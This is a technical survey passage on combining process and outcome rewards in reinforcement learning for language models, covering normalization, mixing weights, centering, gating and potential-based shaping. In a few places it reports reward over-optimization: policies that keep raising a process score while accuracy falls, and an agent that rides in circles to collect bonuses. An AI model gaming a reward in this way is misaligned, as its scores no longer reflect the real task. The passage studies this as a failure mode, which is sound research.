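A few rollouts can sometimes expose a bad scorer. *Rank-Then-Act* (2026) shows an undertrained progress scorer that gave 0.66 to a bad run through a game level and 0.15 to a good one, on a scale from −1 to 1. After proper training, the scorer gave −0.04 to another bad run and 0.77 to another good one.

A reward model can rank trajectories well and still provide a poor training reward. The model in *Event2Reward* (2026) picked the successful robot trajectory over the failed one in about 96% of pairs. When the same model supplied the shaping reward on four tasks, the average area under the evaluation curve was 19.4%, compared with 36.7% for a version trained on a different objective. The ranking came from an output that compared whole trajectories, while the shaping reward came from another output that predicted progress at each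 time step. The designer should therefore test the reward values that will be used in the update.

### Comparing the update with the accuracy gradient

A gradient test measures whether the process reward would push the policy towards more correct answers. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran such tests in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* and then trained on the same kind of reward, so their results show how well a good test score predicts improvement from training.

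Their main process reward is a Monte Carlo estimate. The program cuts each rollout at five fixed positions and samples four continuations from each cut. The reward for each of the six segments is the change in the estimated chance of success from its start to its end. If one in four continuations succeeds from the start of a segment and three in four succeed from its end, the reward is +0.5.

The test uses the gradient of expected accuracy as its reference, which is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises accuracy fastest. Singh and colleagues estimated this gradient from separate continuations so that the reward and the reference would not share sampling errors.

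The first measure is alignment. Outcome-only GRPO credits all the tokens in a rollout equally, so its update is a weighted sum of one vector per rollout. A process reward can produce an update that no weighting of whole rollouts could. The test removes everything such a weighting could reproduce from both the process update and the reference. Alignment is the cosine between the two remainders. It is 1 if their directions match, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite.

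The Monte Carlo reward had alignment scores of 0.97, 0.66, 0.89 and 0.82 on four batches, an average of 0.84. When Singh and colleagues shuffled the same credits within each rollout, alignment fell to about zero. The test can therefore distinguish informative credit from noise of the same size.

The second measure, efficiency, accounts for noise. If u is the update, h the estimated accuracy gradient and E an average over batches, a step of size η changes expected accuracy by at least about

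ηE⟨u, h⟩ − (L/2)η²E‖u‖²,

where L limits how quickly the gradient can change. The best step size gives a gain proportional to

efficiency = (E⟨u, h⟩)² / E‖u‖².

The denominator is the update's second moment, which grows with noise. By this measure, the Monte Carlo reward was 1.56 times as efficient per update as outcome-only GRPO. An individual step estimate can be very noisy, but an update combines hundreds of them, so continuation sampling supplied only 4% of the second moment. Using sixteen continuations instead of four would therefore barely help.

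That 4% may not hold at a cold start. The policy in these experiments already solved about a quarter of the test problems, and the relative sampling error grows as success becomes rarer. The reference gradient has the same weakness because it also depends on successful continuations. If no continuations succeed, it contains no information about how to succeed, and the test is meaningless.

### A well-aligned reward at different weights

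Singh and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on the harder competition problems in the MATH dataset, with 32 updates per run. They centred the process credit within each rollout, normalized it and added it to the outcome advantage with weight λ, leaving the outcome at weight 1. Outcome-only GRPO gained 5.6 percentage points.

The table shows how many points each mixture finished above or below outcome-only GRPO. It includes repeats with two other policies and with a frozen PRM instead of the Monte Carlo estimates.

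| λ | Qwen2.5-1.5B, Monte Carlo | Qwen2.5-7B, Monte Carlo | SmolLM3-3B, Monte Carlo | Qwen2.5-1.5B, frozen PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −0.5 | | | |
| 0.5 | −0.4 | −7.6 | −1.5 | −0.9 |
| 1 | −0.3 | −0.5 | | |
| 2 | −6.5 | −6.3 | −6.2 | −9.0 |
| 3 | −6.4 | | | |
| 4 | −10.5 | −10.0 | | |
| 5 | −12.4 | −21.7 | −9.2 | −13.3 |

The first column has the strongest evidence at low weights, with 14 random seeds for each λ from 0.25 to 1. Those results are statistically equivalent to outcome-only GRPO within 3 points, so a gain or loss of a point or two is still possible. The 7B results, from three to five seeds each, are erratic. The loss grew to 27.2 points at λ = 8 and then shrank to 5.2 at λ = 12. A Phi-4 model instead gained 9.3 points at λ = 0.5 and 8.0 at λ = 5, with a single run at each weight.

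Normalization explains part of the pattern. In the first column, the run at λ = 5 divided the credits by their standard deviation, while the others divided them by the largest absolute value. At λ = 3, switching to the standard deviation increased the loss from 6.4 to 14.0 points.

The process reward did this damage even though its gradient still pointed in the right direction. Singh and colleagues repeated the gradient test every four updates in two pairs of runs at λ = 0.5 and λ = 5. At the high weight, alignment never fell below 0.969, yet accuracy in one run dropped from 25% to 12%. Responses stayed the same length, but the policy's token choices became much more random, and its KL divergence from the starting model was about 30 times that of the low-weight runs. Singh and colleagues consider this consistent with over-optimization, in which a policy keeps raising the process reward in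 ways that no longer improve the outcome.

The step-size formula shows that an update in a good direction can still do harm if the step is too large. The guaranteed gain rises with η up to the best step size, falls back to zero at twice that size and is negative beyond it. A cosine does not measure size, so it cannot rule out this problem. The formula does not give a safe λ either, because the Adam optimizer used in training rescales each update and the policy changes between updates.

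Shuffled credits did less harm than accurate ones. At λ = 4, with the same normalization, runs with accurate credits finished 7.4 points below runs with shuffled ones. This may be because random updates partly cancel between batches while consistent ones add up, but the two kinds of run may also have differed in update size.

How the process score enters the update can matter more than its weight. In a three-seed pilot, Singh and colleagues used a frozen Qwen PRM in the way *DeepSeekMath* describes. Accuracy ended at 4.3%, compared with 40.8% for outcome-only GRPO, and adding the outcome reward did not prevent the collapse. When they used the same PRM only to set a baseline for the outcome reward, accuracy was within 2 points of ordinary GRPO.

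### Trial runs at equal compute

Comparing two rewards after the same number of updates ignores how much compute each update uses. Singh and colleagues gave every method the same budget of generated tokens, counting continuations and discarded rollouts, and also recorded training time. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the budget was 12.25 million tokens.

They compared runs that shared a random seed, training problems and evaluation samples, which removes much of the chance variation from the difference between runs. They also preregistered each study, fixing its hypotheses and main comparisons in a written plan before the runs. They kept the plans in the project's own files instead of a public registry, so the evidence for the plans' dates is file records. The programme took 1,668 runs on six models, but they tested process rewards only on the four Qwen models.

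Continuations took 91% of the tokens generated with the Monte Carlo reward, so the token budget allowed 50 updates with that reward and 584 without it. In the first study, runs with the reward scored 1.5 points higher than runs without it at equal updates, but 14.3 points lower at equal tokens. Generating a continuation takes less time than training on a rollout, so the gap narrowed to 7.8 points at equal training time.

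A larger study repeated the comparison on 12 new seeds with fewer continuations per cut. Another study used 24 seeds and replaced the continuations with a learned critic that predicts success from the policy's internal activations. The figures are again in points relative to outcome-only GRPO.

| Process reward | Equal updates | Equal tokens | Equal training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four continuations | +1.0 | −14.9 | −7.8 |
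| Two continuations | +1.8 | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| One continuation | +1.4 | −6.8 | −2.2 |
| Learned critic, credit for each segment | | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| Learned critic, baseline only | | +0.7 | −0.7 |

Short rollouts exaggerate these losses. At the 380-token limit, 73% of the starting policy's answers were cut off, so each run partly learned to finish within the limit. With 768 tokens and as much training time as outcome-only GRPO, the loss was 3.3 points with four continuations and 1.1 points with one. The 1.1-point loss is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

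Efficiency per token, measured before any training, ranked the three Monte Carlo rewards correctly. To forecast accuracy from it, Singh and colleagues assumed that a reward with half the efficiency would need twice the tokens to reach the same accuracy. The forecasts were 0.8 to 1.8 points too high for all five rewards in the table. A gradient test is therefore precise enough to rule out a reward that would need far too many tokens, but not to confirm a gain of a point or two.

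A trial run also needs a well-tuned baseline. On Qwen3-0.6B, doubling the learning rate raised outcome-only GRPO by 1.9 points, more than any process reward gained at equal compute. Singh and colleagues instead used the compute to choose which problems to train on. They predicted the policy's chance of solving each of 24 candidate problems and trained mostly on those nearest 50%. With an equal token budget, accuracy rose by 1.7 points for Qwen3-0.6B and 0.8 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. The method helped mainly when the policy was likely to fail most of the candidates.

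Small trials can easily miss effects of this size. With 14 pairs of runs, the fixed-update study could reliably detect only gains of at least about 2.5 to 3.5 points. Detecting gains half that size would take roughly four times as many pairs.

Short trials can miss later harm as well. In *PRISM* (2026), which is unrelated to the PRM training method of the same name, a policy trained on a PRM's scores became more accurate at first, but its accuracy then fell suddenly while the scores kept rising. Anyone who ended a trial when accuracy peaked would have approved the reward.

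### How little of this tests a true cold start

The equal-compute results come from models with at most 4 billion parameters, short answers and mathematics problems with numeric solutions. The policies also already succeeded fairly often, which matters more for the choice of λ. If a policy solves 25% of its attempts, about 90% of groups of eight contain both correct and incorrect attempts, so outcome-only GRPO can learn from most of the groups in its extra updates.

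The comparison could look different at a success rate of 1%. Each update used eight groups, so 584 updates would contain about 360 mixed groups, fewer than the 400 groups that the Monte Carlo reward scores in 50 updates. But with four continuations per cut, about 96% of the Monte Carlo estimates would be zero, so many of those 400 groups would provide little training signal.

Singh and colleagues ran one small experiment close to these conditions. They selected problems on which 89% of groups had identical outcomes, nearly all of them failures, and trained with λ = 1. Over three seeds, outcome-only GRPO gained 2.6 points on average and the mixture lost 1.7. The interval for the mixture's difference from outcome-only GRPO runs from −8.7 points to zero. Even a separate model specialized in mathematics solved only 13% of the problems tested with four attempts per problem, so there was little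 progress to detect from continuations.

The experiment also left out the kind of process reward that the ranking check is designed for, so it did not test whether ranking failed rollouts would have helped on these problems. Because the credits within each rollout summed to zero, they could favour one step over another but gave every failed rollout the same total.

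## Combining the two rewards in one update

The effect of the mixing coefficient λ depends on whether the two rewards are added before or after normalization. The first method adds the rewards and then normalizes the total within each group. The second normalizes each reward separately and then adds the resulting advantages. When a group contains both successes and failures, λ limits the influence of the process reward under either method. When every rollout in the group fails, λ has no effect under the first method.

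### Adding the rewards before normalizing

Suppose all four rollouts in a group fail, with process scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. The outcome rewards are zero, so each rollout's total reward is λ times its process score, whether the outcome reward has weight 1 or 1 − λ. If s_i is the process score of rollout i, and s̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the four scores, the GRPO advantage is

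A_i = (λs_i − λs̄) / (λσ) = (s_i − s̄) / σ.

Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the coefficient λ here. At λ = 0.1 the rewards are 0.02, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.06, and at λ = 0.9 they are 0.18, 0.36, 0.36 and 0.54, but both sets give advantages of about −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. A positive λ changes the advantages only if λσ, the standard deviation of the scaled rewards, is about as small as the tiny constant that programs add to the denominator.

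If the fourth rollout succeeds and the process scores stay the same, the advantages at λ = 0.1 become −0.61, −0.56, −0.56 and +1.73. The advantages of the first two rollouts now differ by less than 0.05, compared with 1.41 when all four failed. The same difference in process score therefore affects the advantages about 30 times as much when no rollout in the group succeeds.

With a success rate of 1% and groups of eight, 92% of groups contain only failures. The process reward fully controls the update in those groups, noise included, even if λ is set to only 0.1 to limit the influence of an untested PRM. At a success rate of 30%, only 6% of groups contain only failures, so the influence of the process reward shrinks as the policy improves, even if λ stays fixed. Raising λ slowly from 0.001 doesn't phase the process reward in gradually either, because a group of failures goes from no update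 to a full-sized one as soon as λ is above zero.

Filtering can hide the process reward's effect on groups with identical outcomes. A program that filters by outcome discards these groups before the process reward can affect the update, while one that filters by total reward keeps them.

### Normalizing the rewards separately

The alternative is to compute an advantage from each reward and then add the two:

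A_i = A_out,i + λA_proc,i.

When every attempt in a group fails, A_out is zero and the process advantage is still multiplied by λ. The table compares the two methods on the four failures above. It also includes a variant of the first method that subtracts the mean but does not divide by the standard deviation.

| Method | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Add rewards, then normalize | −1.41, 0, 0, +1.41 | −1.41, 0, 0, +1.41 |
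| Add rewards, then subtract the mean only | −0.02, 0, 0, +0.02 | −0.18, 0, 0, +0.18 |
| Normalize separately, then add | −0.14, 0, 0, +0.14 | −1.27, 0, 0, +1.27 |

Separate normalization also protects the outcome reward in groups that contain both successes and failures. As *Decomposer* (2026) points out, if the rewards are added before normalization, the one with the highest variance can dominate the total whatever the intended weights. Suppose half the rollouts succeed, so the outcome reward has a standard deviation of 0.5, and the process reward is a sum over many steps with a standard deviation of 2. At λ = 0.5, the process reward contributes twice as much variation as the outcome reward. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying LLM Thought from Lens of Optimization*, normalize separately to keep the noise in their process reward out of the correctness signal. Their process reward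 measures how much, and how steadily, parts of the reasoning raise the model's confidence in the reference answer.

Adding the rewards before normalizing them also loses information. At λ = 1, a success with a process score of 0 and a failure with a process score of 1 have the same total, so they get the same advantage. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves the broader result that many different combinations of rewards lead to the same update when the rewards are added first, while normalizing each reward separately generally leads to different updates.

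*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods by training small models to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and another for following the output format. These rewards score whole responses rather than steps, but the arithmetic is the same. The table shows averages over five runs of a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

| Method | Tool-calling accuracy | Correct format |
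|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| Add rewards, then normalize (GRPO) | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| Add rewards, then subtract the mean only | 29.3% | 0% |
| Normalize separately (GDPO) | 32.8% | 80.7% |

With a 3-billion-parameter model, separate normalization raised accuracy by 1.7 points and correct formatting by 0.6. The zero in the third row is more striking, and the cancellation of λ may explain it. When responses in a group tie on correctness, ordinary GRPO gives any difference in format full weight. Without the division, a format reward of at most 1 can be outweighed by a correctness reward that ranges from −3 to 3. If this explanation is right, the magnification that is dangerous with a noisy process reward was useful here because a program can check the format exactly.

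GDPO does not always help. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) lists it as an idea that failed in runs on a small computing budget.

Even when λ has an effect again, that effect is not proportional to λ. In a second experiment, Liu, Dong and colleagues trained models on mathematics with one reward for correct answers and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. A smaller model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness fell at first. For a 7-billion-parameter model, lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often responses exceeded the limit, and only lowering it to 0.25 had a clear effect. A process reward that is much easier to earn than the outcome reward may behave the same way.

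### Where separate normalization still magnifies noise

Dividing the process scores by their own standard deviation can turn tiny differences into large advantages. Scores of 0.50, 0.51, 0.51 and 0.52 give process advantages of −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41, just as 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6 do. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), a paper on training caregiver agents, presents this as a benefit of GDPO, because a rare but consistent signal such as a safety violation still influences the update. But if a PRM's scores vary by 0.01 at random, the policy learns from noise.

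A designer can avoid this by centring the process scores without dividing them, or by setting a minimum for the divisor. With a minimum of 0.1, the nearly equal scores give advantages of only −0.1, 0, 0 and +0.1, while the more spread-out scores keep the same advantages as before. The minimum should be at least as large as the variation in the scorer's ratings of equally good attempts.

After adding the advantages, GDPO normalizes them again across the whole batch so that their size does not grow with the number of rewards. This partly undoes the effect of λ. If every rollout in the batch fails, λ cancels here too. At a success rate of 0.1%, a batch of 512 rollouts contains no success about 60% of the time. A few successes prevent exact cancellation, but the batch's standard deviation stays small, and dividing by it enlarges the advantages. With groups of eight, a success rate of 1% and λ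 = 0.1, a typical process advantage in a failed group grows from 0.1 to about 0.33 if the two rewards are uncorrelated. The outcome advantages grow by the same factor, so the relative weight of the two rewards does not change.

Adam can also cancel much of the effect of λ, the weight on the process reward. It divides each parameter's step by a running measure of that parameter's recent gradients, which largely removes any constant factor. When many batches in a row contain no success, λ multiplies the whole reward gradient and so becomes such a factor. Lowering the learning rate then limits the process reward's influence more dependably than lowering λ.

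### Outcome-conditioned centering

Separate normalization treats correct and incorrect rollouts alike, but a PRM's generosity is most harmful when it goes to incorrect ones. Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, deal with this in a method called PROGRS. For each incorrect rollout, it subtracts the average process score of the incorrect rollouts in the same group. Correct rollouts keep their raw scores. The final advantage is

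A_i = A_out,i + λS̃_i,

where S̃_i is the process score after this step. The incorrect rollouts' process bonuses therefore sum to zero, so the PRM can favour one failure over another but cannot favour failures as a class. For the four failures above, the process bonuses are λ times −0.2, 0, 0 and +0.2. There is no division, so λ keeps its effect and small differences stay small.

Centering matters in groups that contain a success. In a group of eight with one success, the outcome advantage is about +2.65 for the success and −0.38 for each failure. Incorrect rollouts in the PROGRS experiments had an average raw process score of 0.56. With λ = 1 and no centering, an average failure would therefore have an advantage of +0.18, and the update would make a wrong answer more probable.

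Rezaei Ravari and colleagues illustrate this with a problem that asks for the largest value of a fraction in four positive variables. The model assumes that all four are equal and gets 3/4, but the answer is (1 + √5)/4, or about 0.81. Its algebra reads well, and the solution gets a process score of 0.736. The other incorrect attempts also read well, and the incorrect attempts average 0.643. Centering subtracts this average, which leaves the wrong solution with a bonus of 0.093.

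PROGRS gets its process scores from a frozen PRM with 7 billion parameters. It groups the step scores in threes and lowers the score of any group whose values vary widely, on the view that sudden changes in confidence are a sign of unstable reasoning. The experiments trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model on the hardest problems in the MATH dataset. The table shows average accuracy over ten runs. All the PROGRS variants use eight rollouts per prompt.

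| Method | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | Minerva | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only, 8 rollouts | 68.4 | 48.8 | 8.7 | 14.6 | 31.3 |
| Outcome only, 16 rollouts | 69.7 | 52.0 | 8.7 | 18.8 | 32.0 |
| PROGRS | 74.9 | 59.0 | 12.0 | 22.1 | 35.1 |
| PROGRS without centering | 67.8 | 54.0 | 12.0 | 20.2 | 30.8 |
| PROGRS without the variation penalty | 71.8 | 50.5 | 9.3 | 20.2 | 33.5 |

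Removing centering lowered the MATH-500 score by 7.1 points, to slightly below that of outcome-only training. On AMC, AIME 2024 and Minerva, though, the uncentered process reward still did better than the outcome reward alone. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, PROGRS scored highest on MATH-500, Minerva and OlympiadBench, but on AMC it scored 57.0% and an outcome-only run scored 66.0%. The comparison counts rollouts but not the PRM's compute. The paper does not report λ.

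The explanation for the gain is also less settled than the paper suggests. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues argue that subtracting the average leaves the expected gradient unchanged and only reduces noise. This is true if the policy never succeeds, because the same constant is then subtracted from every rollout's reward. If the policy sometimes succeeds, a constant bonus for incorrect rollouts pushes accuracy down, so removing it changes the expected update. Centering also widens the gap between correct and incorrect rollouts, since the correct ones keep their full process scores. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a stronger outcome signal, not from a better ranking of failures.

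At a cold start, nearly every group consists entirely of failures, so centering only subtracts the group's mean. Centering keeps λ under the designer's control, but it cannot correct a process reward model (PRM) that ranks the failures in the wrong order.

### Paying process rewards only on success

Hard gating goes further and pays the process reward only when the rollout succeeds:

R = R_out + λR_proc if the rollout succeeds, and R = 0 if it fails.

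When only successes receive the process reward, the policy no longer gets reward for a failure that looks like progress. But a group of failures again produces no update, as with the outcome reward alone, because the process reward can only rank successes against one another. With a success rate of 1% and groups of eight, only 0.3% of groups contain at least two successes to compare.

Gating works well once the policy succeeds often. In the mathematics experiment with a length limit, Liu, Dong and colleagues also tried giving the length reward only for correct answers. Their 7-billion-parameter model already solved 55.4% of AIME problems before training. With separate normalization, its final accuracy was 57.7% with the gate and 53.1% without it, but the gate also increased the share of responses over the limit from 0.2% to 12.3%. Gating made the effect of the length weight more predictable,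 as more responses exceeded the limit with each reduction in the weight from 1 to 0.25.

A graded outcome reward lets the program give the process reward to rollouts that only partly succeed. If the outcome reward is the share of software tests passed, for example, the program can give the process reward to rollouts that pass at least a quarter of them. This helps only if some rollouts reach that threshold.

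The designer can also treat parts of the process reward differently. A small reward for valid tool calls can stay on throughout training, because it is easy to check and early learning depends on it. The program can reward progress that it confirms, such as a previously failing test that now passes. A reward for brevity or style can apply only to successful rollouts, because a short wrong answer has no value. When every rollout fails, only this last reward is always zero.

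Verma similarly recommends starting with supervised fine-tuning, adding partial credit if the reward stays at zero, and adding a correctness gate once the policy has learned to exploit the combined reward.

### Potential-based shaping

Most step bonuses can change which policy is best. In an early case, an agent rewarded for riding a bicycle towards a goal learned to ride in circles. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that even a bonus given only once per milestone can change which attempts score highest. Lowering λ reduces the problem but may not eliminate it.

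Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that does come with a guarantee. The designer chooses a potential Φ(s), a number for each state s that estimates how promising the state is. For a language model, the state is the problem and the text so far, and a PRM's score can serve as the potential. Moving from state s to state s′ earns

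F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, which reduces the value of later rewards and is usually 1 for language models. The bonus depends on the change in the score, not on the score itself.

To see why this leaves the best policy unchanged, add up the discounted bonuses over an episode that visits states s₀, s₁, …, s_T:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))].

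Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel and leave

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The shaping bonuses form a telescoping sum. If the potential of every final state is zero, they add up to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the episode began. For a given starting state, shaping therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount and leaves the order of the policies unchanged. An agent that goes in circles gains nothing, because negative bonuses cancel any positive ones it earns along the way.

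*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) stresses that the final state of an episode must have zero potential. Otherwise, the term γ^T Φ(s_T) rewards the policy for stopping in a state that the potential overrates. In *PhysEDA* (2026), a paper on chip design, the total bonus depends on the final layout because of this term.

Suppose Φ is 0.3 at the start of the pencil problem. In a correct solution, Φ rises to 0.6, then to 0.8, and drops to 0 at the end. The three bonuses are +0.3, +0.2 and −0.8, which sum to −0.3. In a failed solution, Φ falls to 0.1, stays there, and then drops to 0. The bonuses are −0.2, 0 and −0.1, which also sum to −0.3, so the correct solution still scores 1 more than the failed one.

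### Why the guarantee limits help with failed groups

The same cancellation means that the total bonus cannot rank failed rollouts. The rollouts in a GRPO group all start from the same state, so they have the same total bonus, and subtracting the group average removes it. The guarantee requires this because all failures get the same outcome reward, and a bonus that preserves the order of all policies must preserve that tie.

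Crediting each token with the rewards from its own step onward does not help much. With γ = 1, the remaining bonuses from state s_t sum to −Φ(s_t) whatever the policy does next, so the potential acts as a baseline. It can make the gradient less noisy, but in expectation it does not favour one continuation over another.

Potential differences can provide guidance if the program credits each step only with its own change in potential. A step that raises Φ from 0.3 to 0.6 then earns +0.3, and any later fall reduces the reward of the step where it happens. The guarantee no longer holds, however, because a step that raises the potential by mistake keeps its credit. *TACO* (2026), which trains agents to use tools, takes a related approach. Its potential is the outcome reward the model would earn if it had to answer at that point, and its process reward is the change in potential between two points.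 Because the method normalizes these rewards within a GRPO group, *TACO* presents the theorem as an argument that the reward's form is sound, not as a guarantee for the whole training method.

Potential-based shaping had its classic successes with methods such as Q-learning, which stores an estimated return, called a Q-value, for each action in each state. A shaping bonus raises an action's Q-value before the agent has reached the goal, which guides early exploration.

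### Scaling the potential

Multiplying the bonus by λ gives

λF(s, s′) = γ[λΦ(s′)] − λΦ(s),

which is the bonus for a new potential, λΦ. Any constant λ therefore leaves the optimal policy unchanged, even if it is very large. But the theorem does not cover how long learning takes. According to *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026), a bad potential can slow learning by any amount and can steer exploration away from the useful states.

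Wiewiora (2003) shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a Q-learning agent with potential-based bonuses makes the same updates as an agent with no bonuses whose Q-values start at the potential. A large λ on an inaccurate potential is therefore like starting with large errors in the Q-values. If each visit moves a Q-value 5% of the way to a fixed target, an initial error of 10 takes about 45 visits to fall to 1, and an error of 100 takes about 90. The real delay can be much longer, because the agent may avoid states it underrates. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against assuming the same equivalence for neural networks, so for a language model this is only an analogy.

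### When the potential changes during training

A PRM that learns alongside the policy gives a potential that keeps changing. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved that the optimal policy still does not change if the program records each state's potential when the agent arrives there:

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t),

where t and t′ are the times of arrival at s and s′. The sum then telescopes as before and leaves −Φ(s₀, t₀).

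The middle terms cancel only if the program subtracts the same value on leaving a state that it added on arrival. Suppose a state has a potential of 0.6 when the agent arrives, and the PRM's next update lowers it to 0.4. The program must still subtract 0.6. If it subtracts 0.4, the agent keeps an extra 0.2 that depends on its route. Scoring each rollout with one version of the PRM avoids this problem. Similarly, λ can safely change between rollouts if it stays constant within each one. The proof does not cover other bonuses that change over time.

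Devlin and Kudenko tested the result in a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps. The agent lost 1 point per step and earned 100 at the goal. In one version, every state it entered got a new random potential between 0 and 50, so the bonuses never settled. In another, the random potentials tended to be higher farther from the goal. Over 100 repetitions of 1,000 episodes, agents with either kind of bonus still learned the 41-step route, but they took longer than agents with no bonus. A maze is small enough for Q-learning to visit every state many times, but a language model encounters only a tiny share of possible texts during training, so it may never recover from a misleading potential within a normal run.

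### Success visitation matching

Potential-based shaping preserves the order of all policies, including ties between failures. Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine aim for a weaker guarantee that preserves only the best policy and leaves the process reward free to rank the rest. Their *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) compares the actions in past successes with those in past failures. At step h of an episode, taking action a in state s earns

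r_out(s) + λ × clip(log[w⁺(s, a) / w⁻(s, a)]),

where w⁺ is the share of successful episodes that contained this state and action at step h, and w⁻ is the same share for failed episodes. The clip keeps the logarithm between −β and β, for a limit β that the designer chooses. If an action occurs in 60% of successes and 15% of failures, the ratio is 4 and its logarithm is about 1.39. At λ = 0.1, the action earns a bonus of about 0.14.

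A robot is rarely in exactly the same state twice, so Tsao and colleagues train a classifier to tell steps in successful episodes from steps in failed ones. If the classifier gives a step a probability f of coming from a successful episode, they use f/(1 − f) in place of the ratio. The program updates the classifier as new episodes arrive.

They proved that any policy that maximizes this combined reward also maximizes the outcome reward, for any positive λ and β and any set of past episodes. The proof assumes that an action in a given state always has the same result, and that the program computes the shares by counting. The first assumption matters more because it means that if an action once led to success, the policy can succeed from there again. A bonus for repeating that action therefore encourages the policy towards a success it can achieve. This is consistent with Ng and colleagues,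 who showed that bonuses need the potential-based form when the designer assumes nothing further about the environment.

The guarantee helps little before the first success. With no successful episodes, w⁺ is zero everywhere and every step gets the same penalty of −λβ. At a success rate of 1%, it takes 299 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. Even then, a classifier trained on one success may reward copying that episode, including its irrelevant details.

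The experiments therefore started from policies that already succeeded sometimes, or from demonstrations. On four simulated tasks that a 3.3-billion-parameter robot model solved 10% to 30% of the time, the method reached 90% success in about half as many steps as training with the outcome reward alone. On a real robot arm, it exceeded 80% success on three tasks, while training with the outcome reward alone produced no improvement on two of them.

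One experiment did begin at 0% success, with a policy trained from scratch. Tsao and colleagues supplied 200 successful demonstrations, and the policy learned the tasks. But it did no better than with GAIL, an older imitation method that uses the demonstrations and ignores the outcome reward, so at that stage the policy was apparently learning mostly from the demonstrations. Failures were useful too, since learning slowed when the researchers mixed successful episodes into the classifier's set of failures.

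Tsao and colleagues suggest language models as a next step but did not test them. Writing a proof or a calculation fits the assumption that results are predictable, since adding a given token to a text always produces the same new text. Tasks that involve a search engine or a simulated customer may not fit it, because either may respond differently each time. Long texts also almost never repeat exactly, so counts would be nearly useless and the method would depend on how well the classifier generalizes from a few successes.

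## Choosing a fixed mixing coefficient

The simplest design uses one mixing coefficient for the whole run. Its best value depends on how noisy each reward is and how biased the process reward is. A short derivation shows how noise and bias trade off, and published sweeps show how much the best value varies between training setups.

### The share that minimizes squared error

Suppose the two rewards give separate estimates of the accuracy gradient. The outcome estimate is correct on average but varies between batches, with variance s_o². The process estimate has variance s_p² and also a bias b, an error that is the same in every batch. (For a gradient, variance means the average squared distance from the mean.) If the update gives the process estimate a share w and the outcome estimate a share 1 − w, and their random errors are independent, the expected squared error is

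(1 − w)²s_o² + w²(s_p² + b²).

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the share with the smallest error:

w = s_o² / (s_o² + s_p² + b²).

The table works through three cases.

| s_o² | s_p² | b² | Best process share w | Same mixture as λ, with outcome weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.57 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 9 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

At the best share w, the squared error is s_o²(1 − w), so mixing removes a fraction w of the outcome reward's squared error. A best share of 0.57 removes 57% of it, while the best mixture in the third case removes only 10%.

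Giving the process reward too large a share does more harm than giving it too small a share. Half the best share still gives three-quarters of the possible improvement, while double the best share gives none, and anything above that is worse than using the outcome reward alone. In the third case, an even split has 2.6 times the error of the outcome reward alone.

Larger batches lower the best share for the process reward, because they shrink both variances but not the bias. With four times as many rollouts, the first case becomes (1, 0.25, 4) and the best share falls from 0.44 to 0.19. A long run has a similar effect because it averages over many updates, so the best share for a whole run is probably lower than the formula gives for one batch.

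The two estimates usually come from the same rollouts, so their errors are not independent. Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators*, a paper on statistics, give the general formula. If c is the covariance of the two estimates,

w = (s_o² − c) / (s_o² + s_p² + b² − 2c).

A positive covariance moves the best share further from one half. With c = 0.4, the best share rises from 0.57 to 0.63 in the second case and falls from 0.10 to 0.06 in the third.

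*GAC* (2026) uses the same derivation to mix gradients from supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its target is the designer's preferred blend of the two, so the best mix approaches that blend as the gradients differ more. Setting the preferred share of one gradient to zero gives the formula above. *Shrinking the Variance* (2025) applies a similar trade-off to baselines. The average reward for one prompt is unbiased but noisy, while the average over the whole batch is less noisy but biased, and a blend of the two has lower error than either.

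### What the formula leaves out

The bias in the formula is hard to measure. The obvious estimate is the difference between the two gradient estimates, but that difference contains the random errors of both. Oberst and colleagues point out that when the two estimates are independent, the bias is therefore at least as hard to measure as the original quantity. At a cold start, a designer with enough successful rollouts to measure the bias well could train the policy on them directly.

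Choosing the share from an estimated bias can be worse than not mixing. In one simulation, Oberst and colleagues gave the two estimators equal variances and replaced b² in the formula with the squared difference between the two estimates. The mixture beat the unbiased estimator only when the bias was below about two standard errors. It did worst at roughly three to five standard errors, where the bias was large enough to do harm but still hard to detect. The third case above, with a bias of three standard errors, is at the low end of that range.

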